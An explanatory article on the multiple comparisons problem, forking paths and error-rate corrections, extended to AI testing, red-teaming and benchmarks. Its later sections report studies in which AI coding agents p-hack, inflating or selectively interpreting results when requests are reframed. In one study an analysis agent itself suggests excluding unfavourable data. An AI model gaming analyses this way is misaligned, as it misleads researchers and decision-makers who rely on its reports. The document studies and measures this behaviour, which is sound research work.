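# Multiple comparisons, forking paths and corrections for search breadth in AI

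## Why do many tests make a false finding almost certain?

The multiple comparisons problem is that false findings accumulate as researchers run more statistical tests. Each test has a small chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, so with enough tests at least one false finding becomes close to certain, even if every test is carried out correctly. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1950s, when John Tukey and Henry Scheffé developed early methods for it. It became pressing once genetics and brain imaging began to produce thousands of measurements per experiment. It now also affects people who build and test AI systems, because they try a very large number of things and focus on the few that stand out.

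### A single test

Someone who suspects that a coin is unfair flips it 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, here that the coin is fair, and a statistical test is an attempt to reject it. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails in about 4.1% of 20-flip runs, so the p-value is 0.041. By a widespread convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Fifteen heads would therefore count as evidence that the coin is unfair, but 14 heads (p = 0.115) would not.

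If the coin is fair, the researcher with 15 heads has a false positive, meaning they rejected a null hypothesis that was true. The 5% threshold limits how often this happens, but not how often the test misses an unfair coin. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, 20 flips give a power of about 42%, and 100 flips would raise it to about 98%.

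The 5% figure is the share of fair coins that the test wrongly flags. The share of flagged coins that are fair can be far higher, because it also depends on the power of the test and on how many of the tested coins were unfair.

### From one test to a hundred

Now suppose that a researcher runs several tests at the 5% threshold, and that in every case the null hypothesis is true. One test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If two tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of the other, both avoid it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For m independent tests the probability is 0.95^m, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

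1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

| Tests (m) | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The chance of at least one false positive passes one half at 14 tests, and researchers can run half that many without noticing. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment that combines three factors, which has a 30% chance of producing at least one significant effect when there is nothing to find. The three factors give seven tests, three for main effects and four for interactions, and 1 − 0.95^7 is 30%.

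Real tests are often not independent. Two questionnaires that measure nearly the same thing tend to give false positives together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula implies. In the extreme case, a hundred copies of the same test are equivalent to one test. But a hundred tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% threshold still yield five false positives on average, whether or not the tests are independent.

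### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. The scanner's software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers commonly run a separate test on each. *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* gives the example of a standard image with 902,629 voxels, about 45,000 of which would appear active by chance at the 5% threshold. Early fMRI researchers knew that 5% was too lax and used 0.1% instead. But *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that a typical experiment involves more than 100,000 tests, so even this threshold could produce about 100 false positives.

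*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates the problem with scans of a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using the 0.001 threshold and ignoring any group of fewer than three voxels. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers repeated the analysis with corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even with a permitted error rate of 25%.

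At a threshold of 0.001, we would expect about eight false positives among 8,064 voxels. Sixteen false positives is more than that but not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives in a scan tend to cluster.

In the 2010 journal version of the fish study, Bennett and colleagues counted how often other researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Between 60% and 75% of the relevant fMRI papers in five journals in 2008 used a correction, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at a poster session of one neuroscience conference. Bennett and colleagues did not try to estimate how many published findings about the brain are false, which one scan of one fish can't show.

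The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections. It also gained a reputation as proof that brain scans are unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, call this a misreading and trace it to the salmon paper's only picture of the results, which shows the glowing voxels before correction. The corrected result appears only in the text. They have a good case, since the corrected analysis rightly found no activity in the salmon. They scanned another salmon and again found clusters before correction and none after.

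AI researchers have since run a test similar to the salmon study. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and interpretability research tries to work out what those units do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on BERT, a language model, with its connections set at random so that it had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked many measurements of its internal activity for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a standard one would remove these findings, although random networks can also produce misleading results that no such correction would catch.

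### Two ways to count the damage

A researcher who runs thousands of tests has to choose which error rate to limit. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

A worked example in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* shows how much the family-wise error rate (FWER) and the false discovery rate (FDR) can differ. A laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 describe real effects. With 80% power, it detects 80 of these. At the 5% threshold, it also gets 45 false positives from the 900 hypotheses with no real effect. The FWER, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is almost 100% across those 900 tests. The FDR, which is the share of positive results that are false, is 45 out of 125, or 36%.

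If power falls to 30%, which the paper describes as common in neuroscience, the laboratory detects only 30 real effects. The number of false positives stays at 45, so the FDR rises to 60%, while the FWER doesn't change. The plausibility of the hypotheses matters just as much. If 400 of the 1,000 had described real effects, even at 30% power the laboratory would have 120 true findings and 30 false ones, for an FDR of 20%. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) concludes, partly from simulated experiments, that a scientist who treats p = 0.05 in a single test as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time, and most of the time if power is low.

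Which rate to limit depends on the consequences of a false positive. If a regulator would approve a drug for success on any one of ten outcomes, a single false positive is enough to put a useless drug on the market, so the FWER is the rate to limit. A geneticist who picks 100 genes for further study can tolerate five false positives, so the FDR is more relevant. The choice made no difference for the salmon, because a dead fish has no real effects, so any significant voxel is false and the two rates are equal. When real effects exist, controlling the FWER is stricter than controlling the FDR and results in lower power.

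### The same arithmetic in AI

Nothing in the formula depends on the 5% threshold, or on hypothesis testing at all. If an event has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that an AI system has a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of seeing it and will most likely report a clean result. In 10,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and in 100,000 it is above 99.99%. A search-driven failure is one that is rare on any single attempt but is found because a person or an automated process makes a great many attempts. Running many tests makes false positives likely in the same way, although a failure found by search may be a real flaw, while a false positive is by definition an effect that isn't there.

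Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this calculation to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They note that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore occur regularly after deployment. They give each query i its own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure among N queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N). A few unusually risky queries can account for most of that chance.

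In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models around 100,000 variations of the same school arithmetic problem and took a majority vote over repeated answers. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to turn test results into risk at deployment. Over a million queries like these, one model would fail about 254 times and the other about 614. The failures were also very unevenly distributed. On another problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one of them, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester who never used that fraction could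 run a very large number of queries and miss most of the failures.

In AI training, a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its score on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the developers want. Each change that the training process or the developers try against the proxy counts as a test. The more changes they try, the more likely they are to find one that raises the score without delivering what the developers want.

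The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing the performance of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The number of comparisons here is the number of models, or versions of one model, that developers score on the same questions. This is the closest match to the original statistical problem. If a developer tries 20 changes that do nothing and tests each for improvement at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to help can be as high as 64%.

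Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. The number of attempts is what matters. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a campaign of 198,000 attempts against one of the company's safeguards that found one high-risk vulnerability. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a second campaign of the same size against an unchanged system would have roughly a 63% chance of at least one more success. This is only a best guess, because with a single success the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about one in 36,000 attempts and one in 8 million.

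## How can a single analysis carry the risk of many?

The formula for m tests requires a count of the tests a researcher ran. Often that count is one, yet the risk of a false positive is well above 5% because the researcher chose the test after looking at the data. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Forking paths are analysis choices that would have been different if the data had been different.

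### One test, chosen late

A p-value covers all data at least as extreme as those observed, and nearly all of those datasets never occurred. Calculating it therefore requires an assumption about what the researcher would have done with each of them. The standard formula assumes that the researcher would always have used the same outcome measure, exclusions and comparison. If different data would have led to a different test, some datasets that the formula treats as unremarkable would also have produced a significant result under that test. The real chance of a false positive has to include those results.

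Suppose a course has no effect on exam marks, and a researcher compares people who took it with people who didn't. The researcher plots the results, sees a bigger difference among the men than among the women, and tests the men. If the women had shown the bigger difference, the researcher would have tested them instead. The researcher runs only one test either way, but it comes out significant whenever the larger difference is significant. With two independent groups of equal size and a 5% significance level, that happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Running both tests and reporting the better one gives the same false positive rate. With five such groups, the rate would be 22.6%.

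How much the false positive rate rises depends on how the researcher chooses the test. A researcher who tests whichever sex has more participants is also choosing from the data, but group size is unrelated to the difference in marks, so the rate stays at 5%. The rate can rise at most to what it would be if the researcher ran every possible test and reported any significant result, and it gets closer to that limit the more the choice depends on the results.

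Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ is all the choices that go into the test, such as which people to exclude and which variables to control for. The last column follows from the arithmetic above.

| Procedure | Notation | False-positive rate at the 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only test available | T(y) | 5% |
| One of several possible tests, fixed in advance | T(y; φ) | 5% |
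| One test, chosen in light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) | Between 5% and the rate for the whole set |
| Many tests, best one reported | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The rate for the whole set |

P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. A researcher on a forking path may never see a second result, and so has nothing to hide. Gelman and Loken think this case is much more common, and they regret having called it "fishing" in earlier work, because researchers take that word as an accusation of p-hacking. Researchers who know they ran only one test truthfully deny the accusation and conclude that their p-value is sound. But it is sound only if they would have run the same test had the data been different.

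Gelman (2018) calls this multiple potential testing in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, a reply to a student's question. The student had suggested treating choices about comparisons separately from choices about preparing the data, such as how to classify political independents. Gelman sees little difference, since the researcher could have made either kind of choice differently if the data had looked different.

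### Arm size and politics

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 paper by Petersen and colleagues, which reported that men's upper-body strength influences their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference, and the participants in two of their three studies were college students. They found that arm size was more strongly associated with opposition to redistribution among men of high socioeconomic status, but did not find that men with bigger arms were more opposed overall.

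That result fits the theory, but several others would have too. One is an overall link between arm size and politics, which Gelman and Loken are sure the researchers could have explained in either direction. If the researchers had found neither that link nor a difference by status, they could have compared men with and without older siblings, because evolutionary psychologists take family relations seriously.

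The researchers also had a choice in how to measure political views. In the American sample, the effect was not significant on the scale they had used in Denmark. Two of the items correlated poorly with the rest, and the researchers argued that these items, which were about European-style market intervention, could sound odd to Americans. Without them the effect became significant. The reason for dropping them was sensible, but it came from the data, and with a different sample of Americans the researchers might have kept every item. Gelman and Loken think that good scientists should refine their ideas in light of data, but that the p-value can't be taken at face value when they do. They do not say that anyone searched for significance here.

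Researchers can defend a single analysis by saying that they had the hypothesis before they saw the data. The psychologist Daryl Bem used this defence after publishing experiments in 2011 that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one of them, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures better than chance, but not the position of other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that earlier experiments had led them to expect this result, and that they had done no exploration that called for a correction. Gelman and Loken accept this account but reject the defence, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. If the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, the explanation might have been that arousal interfered with their precognition. If the men had done well on erotic pictures and the women on romantic ones, that would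 have matched known differences between the sexes. Stating the theory in advance doesn't rule out any of these alternative tests. Preregistration is meant to rule them out through a public, dated commitment to the analysis as well as the hypotheses.

### Do tests that nobody ran count?

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who use p-values have already agreed to reason about data that never occurred, so it is reasonable to ask what they would have done with different data. They admit that faulting researchers on this basis seems unfair.

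Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, accepts that answer for one school of statistics and rejects it for others. In the paper's example, a researcher keeps or drops a questionnaire item depending on how well it agrees with the other items in the sample. If the study were repeated many times, some samples would lead to a test with the item and others to a test without it. The repeated studies would therefore include two tests of one hypothesis, which raises the family-wise error rate. Rubin corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold, which gives 2.5% for one fork and 1.25% for two.

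All of this assumes that a test is meant to limit errors over the long run, as in Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as evidence about the sample in hand, and Bayesian statisticians ask how far the observed data should change the probability of a hypothesis. Both approaches start from the test the researcher ran and the sample they drew. Rubin concludes that tests the researcher didn't run are irrelevant under either approach.

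Rubin is right that the answer depends on what the p-value is for. But a reader who wants to know how often significant results are false is asking about a long run of studies, whatever school of statistics the researcher belongs to. In the exam course example, 9.75% of such studies will report an effect that isn't there. The Bayesian approach is also vulnerable, because a researcher who thinks of the men-only hypothesis after seeing the plot, and then judges it to have been plausible all along, has let the data influence the prior probability. Dividing the threshold guards against the worst case. If an item's agreement with the other items is unrelated to the effect under test, the false positive rate was already 5% and the correction only reduces power.

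A finding can still be true if someone thought of it only after seeing the data. A commenter on Gelman's post describes a cancer dataset in which the day of the week of a biopsy had a very strong effect, which nobody would have planned to test for. The laboratory processed most tumours the next day but left Friday's in the freezer until Monday, and the extra time mattered. Gelman prefers to show all the relevant comparisons side by side, ideally in a multilevel model, which estimates each group partly from the others and so pulls extreme estimates toward the average.

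### How quickly a few choices add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term researcher degrees of freedom for the choices left open while a study is under way. To measure how much these choices matter, they simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect, each starting with 20 observations per group. They then allowed a few common kinds of flexibility and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% threshold.

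| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
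| All four | 60.7% |

None of the four liberties alone does much more than double the 5% false-positive rate. Combined, they raise it to 60.7%, about the same risk as 18 independent tests. That figure is for thorough p-hacking, since the simulated researcher looks at every available analysis. Someone who follows one path after a glance at the data will have a lower rate, though it is hard to say how much lower.

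The same paper includes a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be almost a year and a half younger than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). To get this result, Simmons and colleagues repeatedly checked the data as participants came in, left out a third song and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

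### One dataset, many teams

Simulations can't measure how widely real analysts differ, so several groups of researchers have given the same data and question to many independent teams.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to odds almost three times those of light-skinned players (2.93). Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not.

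Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the scans the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. The teams agreed more on the other four. Across all nine, an average of one team in five disagreed with the majority. Teams with very similar brain maps midway through the analysis sometimes reached different answers.

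Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to use survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers catalogued the teams' choices in detail, but 95.2% of the variation in results remained unexplained. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, regard this as the most worrying finding of the many-analyst studies. The unexplained variation suggests that small decisions nobody thought to record had a large combined effect.

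These studies show how many paths there are, but not that any team chose its path because of the result. They also can't give a false-positive rate, because nobody knows the true answers. Some of the spread in results comes from teams estimating slightly different quantities. For the immigration data, there is some evidence that preferences mattered. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, compared teams by their members' views on immigration and found that opponents of immigration tended to report that it reduces support for welfare, while supporters tended to report the opposite.

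### AI agents with opposing beliefs

Gelman and Loken could only argue about what a researcher would have done with different data. When the analyst is an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs analysis code by itself), someone can change the data or the agent and rerun the entire analysis.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants much looser ones. All agents working on a question received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted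 ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its finding. There were 20 agents for each persona, and they produced 160 reports in total. All of them were run in Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

On immigration, human teams with opposing views had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Agents with opposing views differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap, and they also diverged on the other three questions. The agents differed more than people in statistical significance, with a gap between their average Z statistics, which measure an estimate relative to its uncertainty, about nine times the human one.

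In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the two personas got almost identical results in the first round. The gap between them then grew from round to round, and grew again when the agents picked their final model. Two agents saw practically the same negative estimates but interpreted them differently. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to control for those next. Here we can read φ(y), the choice that depends on the data, in a log. Over the whole experiment, models that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative answers, and models that used the yearly flow of arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often, and existing numbers less often, than the anti-immigration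 agents did.

Most of the reports passed review. A different AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160, or 86%. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40, three to a report, and the majority passed 31, or 78%. These figures are slightly weaker evidence of quality because another agent had already repaired faulty statistical inference in the reports before the AI review, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. But the pass rates were similar for both sides of each question, so sloppiness on one side doesn't explain the gap. Reviewers saw a summary of one model and nothing of the other 99, so even careful reviewers could not have noticed the selection.

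Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008 that must have come entirely from the agents' choices. This gap was only 40% of the one on the real data, so much of the original disagreement probably came from agents emphasising different patterns that the data did contain.

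### The m-value

If thousands of analyses of one dataset are defensible, it would help to know where a published result sits among them. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines other data. An m-value holds the data fixed and imagines other analyses. For a reported result t₀ it is

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

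Here Π is a distribution over analyses without major errors, A is an analysis drawn at random from Π, and T(A) is A's result on the data. If only 1% of analyses give a result as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. If the reported result is itself a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such results have an m-value below 0.05.

To estimate Π for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled the models from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents. They kept the 4,392 models that passed review, out of more than 6,000, at a total cost of about $100. The middle 95% of these analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (Z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (Z = 2.9). In effect size, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. On this question,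 the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling people did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. One analysis, which had reported a very strong negative effect (Z = −12.2), had an m-value of 0.03. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with 1% expected. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

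A human analysis can also look extreme because the reference set contains nothing like it, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The m-value depends on Π, which depends on the agents, personas and prompts used to produce it. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked by rebuilding Π with OpenAI's Codex agent. The two versions gave the same result for whether an m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This suggests that the choice of agent made little difference, but both agents could have missed the same types of analysis.

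An m-value also doesn't measure whether a result is true. The best analysis of a dataset may produce a result with a small m-value if few analysts would think of it, while a mistake that most analysts make will produce a result with a large one. An m-value is most useful as a prompt to ask why a result is unusual.

### When do AI agents p-hack?

The agents in that experiment had beliefs but were not told to reach a particular result. For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) told agents to do so in 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request for significant results and called it misconduct. When the researchers reframed the request, the agents complied and inflated their estimates.

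*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to different users. In some sessions the agent itself suggested p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked it to look for any seven-day period with a significant result, and it complied. Another user said that the result would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues don't say how common this was. They now audit finished sessions for p-hacking, because a search that used to take an analyst hours takes the agent seconds.

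Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, directly compared the effects of beliefs and instructions on AI analysts. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on red cards, and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They used five personas, ranging from one that thought the hypothesis implausible to one openly encouraged to p-hack. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 53% to 57% of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, and 21% to 23% of the rest. The auditor caught a good deal of the p-hacking, but support still varied with the persona among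 the analyses that passed.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration data with newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT 5.5 in Codex, running each agent 20 times per condition. Telling the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis hardly changed their estimates, but it did change their conclusions. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3 without the instruction, while Claude Code did so in 18, up from 2. Claude Code rarely did this by openly lowering its standards. More often it set no rule in advance for what would count as support, and only 2 of its 20 conclusions cited such a rule, down from 10 without the instruction.

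Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation and not in estimation. That is a fair description, but it doesn't rule out p-hacking. Their estimates are averages over all the models that an agent ran, and reporting only the best of many tests changes the conclusion without changing that average.

The studies' findings on explicit requests therefore conflict less than they seem to. The agents that refused had been told plainly to produce a significant result, while most of those that complied had been given a request that sounded like normal research and mentioned defensible approaches or valid reasons.

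The disagreement about beliefs is harder to resolve. Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone was enough to make agents' results diverge. Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration belief, on data from the same survey, and the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The prompts may explain part of this difference. Alizadeh and colleagues put the belief in an opening sentence. Miao and colleagues also wrote into each persona that the scientist approaches analysis from this perspective, and they told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round. They had each agent fit 100 models and pick one, and they compared two opposing personas, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared a biased agent with a neutral one. The two experiments also used different language models. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters, but the results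 of Bertran and colleagues also suggest that a belief mentioned once has little effect.

An agent can also report false findings when it has no prior belief to confirm and no pressure to find a result. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly returns on an investment and eight series that might predict them. The agents had to build a forecast and say whether it would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples, none of the series predicted the returns. Claude Opus 5.5 still expected to beat the average in 34% of these samples, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional test that corrected for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%.

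For comparison, in 51% of the 80 samples that made up most of this set, at least one of the eight predictors was significant at the 5% threshold before any correction. The agents made fewer false claims than someone who announced every such predictor would, though three of them not by much. Liu had set no significance level, so the agents' rates reflect the standards of evidence they chose. Those standards were easy to shift. In a related experiment, where some samples did contain a real predictor, Liu added one sentence about earlier research. Opus expected to beat the average in 32% of samples when the sentence was discouraging and in 61% when it was encouraging. Some shift is reasonable, since earlier research is evidence, unlike a scientist's political views.

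Liu then told the three commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. The table shows how often they reported success without and with this rule, first in samples with no predictability and then in samples with a weak but real predictor.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Real predictor detected, no rule | Real predictor detected, with rule |
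| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

One sentence removed nearly all the false positives, but it also removed many of the true findings. For Opus, the tradeoff was about as good as a conventional test's, since a test with a similar false-positive rate detects roughly 39% of real predictors. Sol and Terra were too cautious. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would still have found about 25% of the real predictors, well above the share either of them found.

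## What do statistical corrections guarantee, and what do they cost?

Under Liu's rule, the agents lost true findings as well as false ones, and every breadth correction involves this tradeoff. A breadth correction is any rule that requires stronger or fresh evidence because someone tried many things. The classical corrections raise the required strength of evidence by a calculated amount, which keeps either the family-wise error rate (FWER) or the false discovery rate (FDR) below a level the researcher chooses, usually written α and here set to 5%.

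Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.049, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Seven are below 0.05, so a researcher who makes no correction reports seven findings.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value has to be at or below 0.005, and only the p-value of 0.001 is that low. The method is named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term's history, credits the method to Olive Jean Dunn.

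It works because of the union bound, which states that the chance that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_m) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_m)

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. When each of m tests uses a threshold of α/m, a test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive with probability at most α/m. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which can't exceed α.

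This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, although people often assume it does. Dependence only affects how far the actual FWER falls below the intended 5%. For ten independent tests of true null hypotheses, the FWER is 4.9%. If the ten tests are copies of one another, it is 0.5%, ten times stricter than the researcher intended.

### Holm's procedure

In 1979 Sture Holm published a procedure that gives the same guarantee and sometimes rejects more:

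1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject every null hypothesis before that point and none after it.

In the example, 0.001 is below its threshold of 0.005. The next p-value, 0.0052, fails the Bonferroni correction but passes here because its threshold is 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The third, 0.012, is above its threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.0063, so the procedure stops with two rejections.

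Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below α, whatever the dependence between the tests. If m₀ null hypotheses are true, at most m − m₀ rejections can come before the first false positive, because those earlier rejections are all correct. At least m₀ hypotheses therefore remain at that step, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false positive can only happen if one of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that low, and by the union bound the chance of this is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's is convenience.

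### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the false discovery rate (FDR) in 1995, along with a procedure to control it. Their procedure is still the standard way to control the FDR in many sciences, according to *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026).

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
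3. Reject the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
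| 7 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The fifth p-value is the last one below its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, so the procedure rejects five null hypotheses. Unlike Holm's procedure, it doesn't stop at the first p-value above its threshold. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022, above its threshold of 0.020, the procedure would still have rejected the fourth hypothesis because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

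The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of false positives. If a researcher rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value up to t, m tests produce at most mt false positives on average. If k p-values are that low, the false share is about mt/k. This estimate stays at or below α if t is at most kα/m.

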